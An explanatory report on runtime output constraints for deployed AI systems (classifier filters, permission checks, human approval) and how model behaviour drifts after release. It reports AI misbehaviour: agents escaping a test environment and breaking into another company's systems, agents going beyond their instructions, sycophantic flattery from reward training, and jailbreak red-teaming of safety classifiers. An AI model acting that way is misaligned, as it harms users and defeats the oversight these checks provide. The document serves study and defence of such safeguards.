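# Runtime output constraints on AI systems whose behavioural conditions change and are hard to observe

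## The parts of a deployed AI system and who can see them

A runtime output constraint is a check that allows, changes or blocks an AI system's outputs or actions while the system is in use. For example, a shop's chat assistant might have a constraint that blocks any reply containing a card number, and a coding assistant might have one that blocks commands that would delete files. Organisations add these checks because training alone does not guarantee what a language model will write or do.

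The people who design an output check test it on the system as it is at the time and decide how strict to make it. Afterwards, the system's behavioural conditions keep changing. These conditions are everything besides the current request that shapes what the system does, including the model, its hidden instructions, the records it draws on and the software around it. The designers may not be able to see these changes. The check can then keep running as designed on a system that no longer behaves as it did during testing, without their knowing.

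In a hypothetical example, a retailer runs a refund assistant on a language model that it rents from an AI company. The AI company is the provider, which develops and serves the model, and the retailer is the deployer, which runs a product on top of it. The assistant writes 1,000,000 replies to customers a month, and 100 of them break the retailer's refund policy, for instance by promising money back on an order that is too old. A filter, which is an output constraint, scores each reply with a classifier before it reaches the customer and blocks any reply whose score exceeds a threshold. It catches 95 of the 100 bad replies, a detection rate of 95 per cent, and the other five reach customers. These figures are invented, and a real retailer would have trouble establishing such figures because it would need another way to find the bad replies that the filter missed.

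### One reply, from request to delivery

A customer writes that her headphones, delivered five weeks ago, have stopped working, and she asks for a refund. The retailer allows refunds for thirty days.

Much of what will shape the answer existed before she typed anything. The model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training produced. They stay fixed while the model is in use, so it learns nothing lasting from her conversation. Before release, providers usually train the model further on examples of good answers and on human preferences. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, stresses that this later training alters the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills. If the model learned to refuse certain requests during this training, removing a filter will not stop the refusals, because they come from the weights.

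The retailer's application, an ordinary program, builds a longer text around her message before sending it to the model. This text starts with the system prompt, which *Deployment safety*, an explainer from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), describes as further instructions that the application adds invisibly to every request. The retailer's system prompt contains the thirty-day rule and an instruction to be courteous. Next comes the conversation context, which consists of the earlier messages in the same exchange and any documents the application has fetched. The model can use this material only while it fits into the context window, the limited amount of text that the model can process at once.

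Stored memory lies outside the model, in customer profiles, logs and document collections, and the application copies selected items from it into the prompt. For example, it might include a note that an employee once granted this customer a late refund as a favour. The note may affect the answer, and she doesn't know it exists. Lin attributes much of the confusion about what chatbots "remember" to people conflating the weights, the context and the external store. For the retailer, the useful question is where a piece of information is stored and how it gets back into a prompt.

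The assistant also has tools, which are functions the model can call through the application. One looks up an order and another issues a payment. The application gives the model a written description of what each tool does and which arguments it accepts, as *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (2026) explains. When the model requests the order record, the application runs the lookup, puts the delivery date into a new prompt and calls the model again. A system that works through a task in many such steps is an agent.

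Each of these calls goes to the serving software, which holds the weights and runs the calculation on graphics processors or similar hardware. The application builds the prompts and interprets the outputs, so the serving software receives only standard model calls. The calculation yields probabilities for the next fragment of text, and settings at this layer govern how the software picks a fragment. A host may store the weights in a coarser numerical format to save memory, a practice called quantization, which *Ventor-QTest* (2026) lists among the things that can affect accuracy. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a survey of what AI companies disclose about changes after release, found that the host Together AI states the precision at which it serves the open model gpt-oss-120b. Groq, another host, serves the same weights but does not state the precision.

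The output constraint comes last. The draft reply tells the customer that her refund is on its way, which would be correct for someone whose parcel arrived last week. It breaks policy only because of the delivery date, which appears in the order record but not in the reply. The position paper *AI Runtime Infrastructure* (Cruz, 2026) argues more generally that safety filters typically work outside an agent's loop of steps and lack access to its accumulated state. A deployer can also pass the order record to the filter, but then someone has to anticipate that the delivery date will matter.

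A system may also have more than one filter, under different owners. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure service applies content filtering to OpenAI models by default, while OpenAI's own developer interface does not apply that filtering. From outside, it can be hard to tell a filter from a trained habit. Lin gives the example of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, whose developers trained political censorship into the weights, and whose official app adds server-side filters that interrupt or overwrite replies. Researchers could separate the two because DeepSeek published the weights. With a closed model, someone who receives a refusal cannot tell whether it came from the model's training or from a filter.

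### Inputs, system and rule

To identify change, the retailer needs a baseline, a record of past behaviour to compare with later behaviour. Drift is a change over time, relative to that baseline, in the system's behaviour or the conditions behind it. A monitor is a process that measures the running system and raises an alarm but does not itself block anything. The filter checks one reply at a time, while a monitor might track the weekly share of replies that promise a refund and alert an employee when that share doubles. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a full report for NIST, the US standards institute, covers the difficulties of monitoring.

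Suppose that the number of blocked replies rises by half in January. The cause may be a change in the inputs, such as more customers returning Christmas presents, rather than a change in the assistant. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, add that users adapt to a system's outputs and find unplanned uses for it, so the inputs partly depend on the system itself.

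The system may also have changed, because the provider put new weights behind the old model name or a colleague reworded the system prompt. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) counts weights, prompts, retrieval, misuse classifiers, inference settings, hardware and serving software among the layers behind a single name, and providers update these on their own schedules. Misuse classifiers belong on that list because a provider can change them as easily as it can change the model.

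The remaining possibility is that the retailer has cut the refund period from thirty days to fourteen and adjusted the filter to match. The same reply to the same customer can then go from correct to a violation overnight, even though the model's weights have not changed. People can also dispute the standard when nothing has changed. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the argument over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found racial disparities in its false-positive rates, the share of people whom the tool wrongly marked as high-risk. The developer used the same data to argue that the tool was fair by another measure, calibration across groups.

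A count of blocked replies does not distinguish these cases. Christmas returns call for patience, a new model for a fresh test of the filter, and a new rule for a new set of labelled examples. The retailer would need dated records of all three changes. It can record the returns and any rules it sets itself, but the provider holds the history of the model and often that of the rules. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of nine providers tied its content policy to particular model versions, so an outsider cannot work out which revision of the policy governed a model at the time of its safety tests.

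### Who can see what

Auditors distinguish kinds of access to an AI system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Bucknall and Chan, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to query a system and observe its outputs. White-box access also covers the system's inner workings, such as the weights and the intermediate values the model computes. Outside-the-box access covers documentation, code, data, deployment details and the results of internal tests.

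Vadlamani and colleagues write that a company's internal teams typically have white-box access, trusted third-party auditors have intermediate access, and outside researchers and users have only black-box access. Their scheme omits deployers, who often set the output constraint. A deployer's access follows from the split between application and serving software. The table applies this split to the refund assistant, assuming a closed model hosted by the provider. The details will vary by contract.

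| Part | Provider | Deployer | Outside auditor | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | No, only a model name or version | Rarely, by agreement | No |
| System prompt and tools | The text sent with each call | Yes, for those it wrote | If the deployer shares them | Usually not |
| Context and stored memory | The parts sent with each call | Yes | If the deployer shares logs | Her own messages |
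| Serving software | Yes | Little beyond response metadata | Rarely, by agreement | No |
| Output constraint | Its own filters | Its own filters | If the owner documents them | Only a refusal or altered reply |
| Real-world result | Rarely | Complaints, refunds paid | If the deployer shares records | Her own case |

The retailer can see everything it wrote itself but almost nothing of what it rents. It can, however, choose which model name to call. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025), a catalogue of poor practices in software built on language models, warns against using a general alias, because the weights, prompts and safety filters behind it can change without notice. It recommends naming a dated, fixed version. This helps, but the retailer still has to trust the provider about which model the name refers to. All nine providers in Abraham and Bucknall's survey offered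 versioned names, and seven published quantitative safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering a call was the one in the safety report. A single rater did the scoring, but this matters less when every provider scores zero than when the distinctions are fine, and the survey included a specific search for counterexamples to each such result. Over two months, Ristea and Mavroudis recorded at least 37 different backend labels behind each OpenAI model name they queried, including dated versions. This suggests that the serving configuration changed, but not necessarily that the replies did.

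The provider holds the weights and receives the text of every call, but it cannot tell from a standard model call whether the refund rule in the prompt is still the retailer's current one, or whether the payment that followed was right.

Outside auditors have only the access that the other parties grant them. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), published in January, external evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on closed models. Access can remain limited even after a serious incident. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation, in six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, report that the investigators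 had seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information. Even a longer visit would not have revealed later changes to the system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives switching off a safety feature as an example of a small change with large consequences, and concludes that high assurance needs continuing signals of change.

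### Withheld or unreadable

The "No" entries in the table reflect two obstacles, lack of access and lack of understanding. A provider's hidden instructions are plain text that anyone could read if the provider published them, so the only obstacle is access. Disclosing the weights would solve only part of the problem, because the retailer would then have a very large file of numbers in which nobody could look up the refund policy.

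Burrell (2016), in *How the machine 'thinks'*, distinguished three forms of opacity. The first is deliberate secrecy, and the second is technical illiteracy, where the reader lacks the training. The third, which *Data over dialogue* (2025) quotes as "cognitive mismatch", arises because the mathematics of a trained model does not translate into reasoning on a human scale. Hiring an engineer helps with illiteracy but much less with the mismatch. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) adds that even people who could understand such a machine in principle may fail in practice because it has too many weights and connections to examine.

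Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that forced disclosure would largely cure the opacity of COMPAS, a statistical model that any trained reviewer could assess, but that disclosure becomes less effective as systems grow more capable than their overseers. Rost was the only person to rate the six governance arrangements in the paper, and offers the pattern as a hypothesis. An experiment by Goyal and colleagues addresses a narrower version of this point. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of a target model each auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how large the auditor was. For estimating whether a classifier treated two groups differently, extra queries and computing power helped more than deeper access. For detecting whether a developer had passed off the response to one input as the response to another,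 access was decisive. For detecting lies by four large language models, access to one layer of internal values gave most of the benefit, and further access did not always help with kinds of lie that were absent from the training data. The first two tasks used small classifiers built for the purpose, so the exact trade-offs may not carry over to commercial systems. Still, the value of internal access evidently depends on the question and on having a method for interpreting the internals.

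A company can sometimes detect that a model has changed without inspecting it. Replicate, another hosting company in the survey by Abraham and Bucknall, labels each deployed version with a content hash, a short code computed from the files, so that a changed file gets a different code. A retailer that recorded the code when it tested its filter could later compare codes to tell whether the model had changed. It would still have to examine the replies to learn whether the new model offers refunds more readily.

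## How output constraints work and what they can enforce

The refund assistant's filter scores text with a classifier. The retailer can also write fixed rules, inspect each tool call before the application carries it out, or ask an employee to approve actions. One product can combine all of these methods, as Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code does. The methods differ in what information they receive, what they decide and what they retain from one decision to the next.

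### Fixed rules and format checks

A fixed rule tests text or a structured request against a condition a programmer has written. For example, the retailer might block any draft that contains sixteen digits in a row to keep card numbers out of replies. A format check tests structure. The application can reject a call to the payment tool before it runs unless the model has supplied an existing order number and a positive amount.

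A fixed rule can also enforce the thirty-day limit if it applies to the payment call, where the application can fetch the delivery date, count the days and refuse to pay. Most fixed rules keep no state between decisions. A cap of two late refunds per customer per year would be an exception, because the application would have to count earlier ones.

These checks always give the same result for the same text, and anyone who can read the rule can find out why it blocked something. But they cover only the cases that whoever wrote them foresaw. For example, a check that blocks sixteen-digit numbers to protect card details will miss a card number spelled out in words and block a harmless parcel number.

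### Classifier filters

Nobody can list every wording that amounts to promising a refund, so a classifier, often itself a language model, learns to recognise such promises from labelled examples. An input filter scores the customer's message before the model answers, and an output filter scores the draft reply. Either filter can miss a violation that is clear only when the message and reply are read together. For example, "Yes, that's fine" may break the refund policy, depending on what the customer asked. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses an exchange classifier, which scores the reply together with the conversation that led to it.

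Chat products usually display a reply while the model is still generating it, so a filter that waited for the complete reply would delay the display. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained an output classifier to estimate after every token (a word or fragment of a word) how likely the complete reply is to be harmful. When the estimate exceeds a threshold, the software stops the reply, but the user may already have read the beginning. During testing, a fault in the surrounding software let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply, which at first looked like a successful attack on the classifier.

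A filter that scores complete texts needs no state, but one that scores text as it appears usually keeps a little so that a single odd word doesn't cut off a good answer. Cunningham and colleagues used a running average of the scores, which requires storing only one number. *Qwen3Guard-Stream*, another such filter, counts a reply as unsafe only after two consecutive unsafe predictions. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) uses the same rule in most of its experiments.

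The deployer may also choose what happens after a high score. *PGuard* (2026) describes a filter that can report a flagged reply, interrupt it or steer the rest of the text. If the deployer chooses only reporting, the filter becomes a monitor.

### Permission checks on tool calls

When an agent proposes a command or payment, a permission check determines whether the application will carry it out. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the steps for a mode in which the software makes most of these decisions without asking the user.

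The first checks are fixed rules, which allow tools that cannot change anything, such as those that read or search files, and actions that the user has chosen always to allow. Auto mode does not apply user rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, because they would let the most dangerous commands run unchecked. The application also allows edits to files inside the project folder, and the user can review these edits later through version control.

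Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project, goes to a classifier. The classifier first gives a quick yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, it considers the same material again and reasons in writing before it decides. It judges both whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. A request to clean up old branches of a code repository, for example, does not authorise the agent to delete the copies on a shared server.

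For this judgement, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and the tools' results so that persuasive text in either cannot influence the decision. As a result, if the user never named the job that the agent is trying to cancel, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent found the job's number in a query result or made it up.

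The system keeps more state than a simple filter, using the session so far and a count of refusals. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, it hands control back to the user, or ends the process if no user is present. Before that point, it gives the agent the reason for each refusal so the agent can look for a safer method. After a wrongful refusal, the agent can therefore usually continue the task with one retry.

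### Human approval

With human approval, a person answers the same question after seeing the proposed action, and may know things that a classifier isn't given. An employee at the retailer might remember that the headphones had a known fault. The state is held in the person's memory and attention, and attention declines with repetition.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. That alone does not show carelessness, since most commands are probably safe. The company also had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers refused 13.6 per cent of these commands, while the auto mode classifier blocked 89 per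 cent of them. Human refusals fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after fifty or more prompts, but the classifier's rate did not change with session length.

Anthropic was testing its own product before making it the default, and the testers were not working on their own projects. Developers with their own database at stake might read more carefully. Even so, the gap is wide, and human review added little to the classifier in this setting because people refused only six commands that the classifier would have allowed. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

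How often the system asks for approval also matters. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of whole plans presented for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. A retailer that asked an employee about every refund might get less scrutiny than one that asked only about unusual ones. Some systems have no time to ask. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) gives the example of automatic emergency braking, which has to act faster than a person can react.

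### Setting a threshold

To set a threshold, the retailer needs past replies that people have labelled as acceptable or as violations. It runs the classifier on both groups and counts how many violations and how many acceptable replies the filter would block at each possible threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both numbers. A common approach is to set a limit on blocked acceptable replies and choose the threshold that blocks the most violations within it.

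Sharma and colleagues did this for an input and an output classifier together. Of the threshold pairs they tried, they kept the one that caught the most attacks within several limits on wrongful refusals. In longer conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with chatbots, the filters could raise the false-positive rate by at most 0.5 percentage points. The limit was 5 per cent for single messages from the same collection, and an increase of 5 percentage points for OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The choice of test material matters because some classifiers react to alarming words, as *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) notes of several language models used as filters. Such a classifier might block a customer who asks how to kill the background noise in her headphones.

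Even a low false-positive rate can leave most flags wrong when violations are rare. Suppose that the retailer's filter wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of acceptable replies. Of its 1,000,000 replies a month, 999,900 are acceptable, so the filter blocks about 1,000 good replies beside the 95 bad ones it catches. Only 95 of 1,095 flags are right, or about 9 per cent. In general, if *p* is the share of replies that break the policy, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false-positive rate, then

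share of flags that are right = *pD* / (*pD* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

Here *p* is 0.0001, *D* is 0.95 and *F* is 0.001. If the retailer could cut the false-positive rate from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent without losing any detections, about 49 per cent of flags would be right. But raising the threshold would normally lose some detections, so a gain that large would probably require a better classifier.

Whether 9 per cent is good enough depends on what happens to a blocked reply. If it goes to an employee, the retailer has about 36 replies a day to review, which may be manageable. If the customer automatically receives a refusal, about 1,000 customers a month receive one by mistake.

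A second, more careful check can remove many false flags, but it also overrules some correct ones. Anthropic measured this in its two-stage permission classifier. On 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, the false-positive rate was 8.5 per cent for the quick first stage and 0.4 per cent for the full process. On 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, the share that got through rose from 6.6 to 17 per cent. With so few cases, the true rate for the full process could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to.

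### The best measured filters

The most thoroughly tested filters are meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons through jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. To build them, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. They had language models generate training examples from it, then trained one classifier for inputs and another for outputs.

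Of 405 people invited, about 183 actively red-teamed a prototype, meaning they deliberately tried to make it fail. They were offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on most questions in a field. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody submitted a method that got the prototype to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. But the prototype also refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable as a product.

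The better-known figures come from a later version that covered chemical weapons. The guarded model refused 95 per cent of automatically generated attacks that the researchers had held back from training, against 14 per cent for the model without classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the classifiers increased refusals by 19, or 0.38 percentage points. They also added 23.7 per cent to the computation needed to run the model. The human testers had not tried to break this version. Anthropic later disclosed in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* that participants in a bug bounty programme for the first generation had found one universal jailbreak.

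For the successor, published in January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. The first, kept as a reference, uses the two separate classifiers. The second replaces them with one exchange classifier. The third adds a classifier that uses less compute and passes only suspicious exchanges on to the exchange classifier. The fourth replaces that added classifier with an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal numerical state. The table gives their results. A high-risk find is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

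| Design | High-risk finds | Computing cost of the filter, relative to the reference | Share of live queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (reference) | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier together | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

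Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design without finding a universal jailbreak. The clearest result is the saving in computation. The probe sent only about 5.5 per cent of live traffic to the external classifier, and Anthropic estimates that the safeguards add roughly 1 per cent to the model's computation in total. The security ranking is much less certain because it rests on few finds (one, two, five and thirteen), and the testers' questions and rewards changed between rounds.

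The improvement in wrongful refusals is also smaller than Anthropic's figures suggest. Anthropic describes the final design's 0.05 per cent refusal rate as refusals of harmless queries, an 87 per cent drop from the first generation's 0.38 per cent. But Cunningham and colleagues define the 0.05 per cent as the share of all queries refused, rightly or wrongly. The 0.38 per cent was the increase in refusals over an unguarded model, measured on a small sample. Cunningham and colleagues found that the older design refused 0.073 per cent of queries in live traffic, so the final design reduced refusals by about a third.

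None of these tests gives a detection rate for live traffic, because nobody knows how many violations the filters missed there. The results also wouldn't carry over to the retailer's assistant. Weapons instructions are dangerous whoever asks for them, so the text of the exchange contains most of the information needed to detect them. A promised refund may be a violation only because of a delivery date, which may not appear in the text.

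Other companies also put a cheap screen before an expensive check. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), the idea goes back at least to 2001, when Viola and Jones used a fast first layer in image recognition to discard most of the picture regions that contained no object of interest. *Exstill* (2026), which reviews how large AI companies screen live traffic, reports that Google DeepMind's version consults a language model on about 8 per cent of traffic. This combination outperforms the language model alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. OpenAI uses small classifiers to select material for a slower reasoning model, which sometimes runs without holding up the reply. A check that finishes after the customer has read the answer can raise an alarm but cannot block the answer. *Exstill* also notes a weakness of all such sequences, which is that the strong classifier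 never receives violations that the cheap screen misses.

Filters that reason before deciding have also become faster. *RealGuard* (2026) compares several on weighted F1, a score out of 100 that reflects both missed violations and wrong flags. For harmful requests, GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning, scored 81.0 and took 792 milliseconds. RealGuard, which reasons through internal calculation without writing it out, scored 82.8 in 57 milliseconds. Llama Guard 4, which does not reason before deciding, scored 65.5 in 62 milliseconds. RealGuard's developers reported these test-set results themselves. Test sets also usually contain a far higher share of violations than the retailer's one in 10,000, so a high score does not mean that most flags would be right in use.

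### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a run

Even a check that never misread a text could not enforce every policy. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), asked which policies a mechanism can enforce if it observes a program's steps one at a time and can only stop the program when the next step would break the policy. He called this mechanism a monitor, though it can block steps as well as observe them.

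Schneider treated a run of a program as a sequence of steps, which may be infinite. He showed that such a mechanism can enforce a policy only if three conditions hold. The policy must judge each run on its own, without comparing it with other possible runs. If *r* is a finite run that the policy forbids, then every continuation of *r* must be forbidden as well, because the mechanism cannot let a violation pass in the hope that later steps will make up for it. And if the policy forbids a run *s*, the violation must already show after some finite number of steps:

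if *s* is forbidden, then for some *i* the first *i* steps of *s* are forbidden

Policies that meet these conditions are called safety properties. Informally, they state that some bad thing never happens.

In one of Schneider's examples, a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The mechanism needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". It starts in the first state, moves to the second when the program reads a file, and from then on stops the program if it tries to send anything. A program violates this policy at the moment it sends a forbidden message, so the policy passes the test.

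The mechanism cannot enforce a policy that every customer who pays for a service must eventually receive it. However long the customer has waited, the seller might still deliver at the next step, so no finite part of the run proves a violation. The mechanism can stop the seller from doing anything else after taking the money, but it cannot make the seller deliver. For the same reason, the retailer's filter can block refunds that customers are not owed but cannot ensure that they receive the refunds they are owed.

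If the retailer promises a refund within fourteen days, a violation can be detected once the deadline passes. But Schneider pointed out that a mechanism must be able to prevent the step that breaks the policy, and it cannot stop time from passing. His conditions are therefore necessary but not sufficient. The mechanism must also receive every relevant step, and the program must not be able to alter the mechanism's records. An agent allowed to edit its own permission settings would violate that last requirement.

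Policies about what an observer can infer fail for another reason. Suppose the retailer does not want its replies to reveal which customers it suspects of fraud. The reply "We need three more days" gives suspects away if only they receive it, but a check that examines one reply at a time cannot tell who else received it. Schneider showed that mechanisms of this kind can prevent such leaks only by enforcing a stricter policy, which may also forbid harmless runs. The retailer could, for example, ban all mention of delays. A more accurate classifier would not remove these theoretical limits on filtering by meaning.

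Besides stopping a run, many real constraints can delete a sentence, replace a reply or delay an action. Later theorists modelled such mechanisms as edit automata, which can suppress a program's actions and insert others, and proved that some of them can enforce policies that are not safety properties. Suppose the assistant writes "your refund has been paid" before it has called the payment tool. A constraint that can only stop the assistant would have to end the conversation, but one that can edit could hold the sentence back until the payment goes through. Enforcing these additional policies requires a constraint that can perform or delay the relevant action, which a filter attached only to the outgoing text often cannot do.

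In Schneider's theory, the mechanism also recognises each relevant step without error. He warned that people must still make the formal rule match what they mean, since a program may have many ways to send a message, some obscure, and the rule must cover them all. A classifier recognises steps only with some probability, so a policy can be enforceable in principle while a particular filter for it misses one violation in twenty.

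### The case for output constraints

Despite these limits, separate checks such as output constraints can stop much of what safety training lets through. Sharma and colleagues measured how many of a sample of their red-teaming prompts succeeded against different versions of the system. About 16 per cent succeeded against a model with no safety training, and about 14 per cent against one with it. Adding an input classifier reduced the figure to 2 per cent, and adding an output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5 per cent. The testers had written these prompts for a guarded system, often disguising their questions, so the figures do not show how well safety training works in general.

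A fixed rule takes almost no computing power, and the best of Anthropic's filters adds about 1 per cent. More extensive checks can take much more. *Exstill* notes that OpenAI reported using significant computing power to monitor all tool use by its Astra model.

An output constraint can also work without changing the model's weights, which matters to a retailer that rents a model and cannot retrain it. *COGNIT-Guard* emphasises this advantage for stand-alone filters, which can protect closed models and applications that use several models. Probes are less independent because they rely on one model's internal values. Anthropic's cheapest design, which uses probes, therefore suits a provider better than a deployer.

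Auditors can inspect a constraint more easily than a model's training. They can read a fixed rule, check the labelled examples behind a threshold, and compare logged decisions with the policy. For a classifier trained from a constitution, they can read which kinds of content its developers meant to block, but they need tests to learn what it actually blocks. In Schneider's theory, when several mechanisms run together and each can only stop the program, the combination enforces all of their policies. The retailer can therefore check card numbers and refund limits separately, and a different person can maintain each check. Wrongful blocks also accumulate, so two filters that each wrongly block 0.1 per cent of good replies may together block up to 0.2 per cent.

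Finally, constraints are quick to change. When the refund period falls to fourteen days, a programmer can edit one number in a fixed rule. A classifier takes more work, but Sharma and colleagues designed theirs so that developers can revise the constitution, generate new examples and retrain. Anthropic updated its permission classifier after Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found weaknesses in a two-week test. The company mainly gave the classifier more information about the environment, such as whether a code repository was public. On a set of attacks that Anthropic had never received, the revised classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the earlier version had caught.

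## How behavioural conditions change after release

The retailer set its filter's threshold using past replies, so the detection rate it measured applies to the assistant that wrote those replies. Some later changes happen suddenly, when an engineer at the provider puts new weights behind a model name, edits a system prompt or alters the serving software, or when a customer trains the model further on its own data. Others build up during use, as a conversation gets longer, notes accumulate in a memory store or an agent rewrites its own instructions.

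It is often hard to tell from the symptoms which kind of change has happened. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate ordinary software, distinguishes the stage at which a failure becomes visible from the stage at which its cause entered the system. An agent that makes a wrong payment halfway through a long task may have learned a faulty behaviour in training, received too broad a permission at installation, or used a tool that changed last week.

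Much of the evidence on sudden changes comes from post-mortems that companies publish after something has gone wrong. These give dates and causes that outsiders could not have established. But companies choose which of their own failures to write about, so post-mortems cannot show how often such changes happen.

### New weights

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its chat service ChatGPT, and the new version began to flatter users, validate their doubts, and encourage anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this to reinforcement learning, the training stage in which several reward signals score the model's replies and high-scoring replies become more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and newer data. Each change had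 looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably added to the sycophancy, since people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

The update generally did well in automated tests of behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users, and no pre-release test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the test results and the user trial and released it.

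The problem was clear by the Sunday after the release. OpenAI edited the system prompt that night to soften the effect and began restoring the old weights on Monday. Within about five days, users had the new weights, then the new weights with a new prompt, and then the old weights again. A baseline recorded on Monday morning would have captured a combination that lasted about a day. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the difference to be subtle.

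A habit can also grow across several releases. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models came to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent, which did not look especially alarming at the time. After a larger rise with GPT-5.4, OpenAI connected the habit to "Nerdy", an optional playful personality. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin", so the word was roughly 80 times as common in its responses as in others. The reward signal for this personality had favoured replies with creature words in 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI audited.

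OpenAI had applied that reward only in the Nerdy setting, but during training creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop in which some of the model's replies, including ones that mentioned creatures, became examples for later training. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality but still mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4. Its training had started before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction to the system prompt of its coding tool, Codex. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant appeared twice in the prompt.

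No filter would have had a reason to block a mention of a goblin. But a reward for friendliness that happened to favour generous promises could spread a habit of offering refunds in the same way, and the retailer would see only a slow rise in refund offers over several model versions.

### Serving faults

A change in the serving software can alter a model's replies even if the weights stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes a period of poor replies from its Claude models to three overlapping faults in August and September 2025.

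The earliest fault was a routing error that sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a much longer context window. It affected 0.8 per cent of requests at first, but a routine load-balancing change raised the share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour. A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have the next one sent there too. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message misrouted. Others noticed nothing, and the complaints seemed to contradict each other.

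Another fault was a misconfiguration that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been rare. Someone who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer.

The last fault affected the step in which the software picks the next token from the most likely candidates. It used an approximate method to find these candidates faster. Anthropic's engineers removed an old workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem, but the workaround had been masking a fault in the approximate method. Without the workaround, the software dropped the most probable token in some conditions. The fault depended on how many requests the hardware processed together and on whether debugging tools were running, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

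Anthropic's usual checks include benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and a trial release to a small group. These checks missed these faults partly because the model often recovered from an isolated mistake and still completed the task. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those users had not reported as feedback. Anthropic has since said it will run quality tests continuously on its production systems.

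Faults also varied by platform, so two retailers renting the same model could have seen quite different behaviour in the same month. Misrouting peaked at 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004 per cent on Google's Vertex AI. The other two faults did not affect outside platforms.

### Settings and system prompts

In the spring of 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse, although Anthropic's developer API was working normally. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product built around the model.

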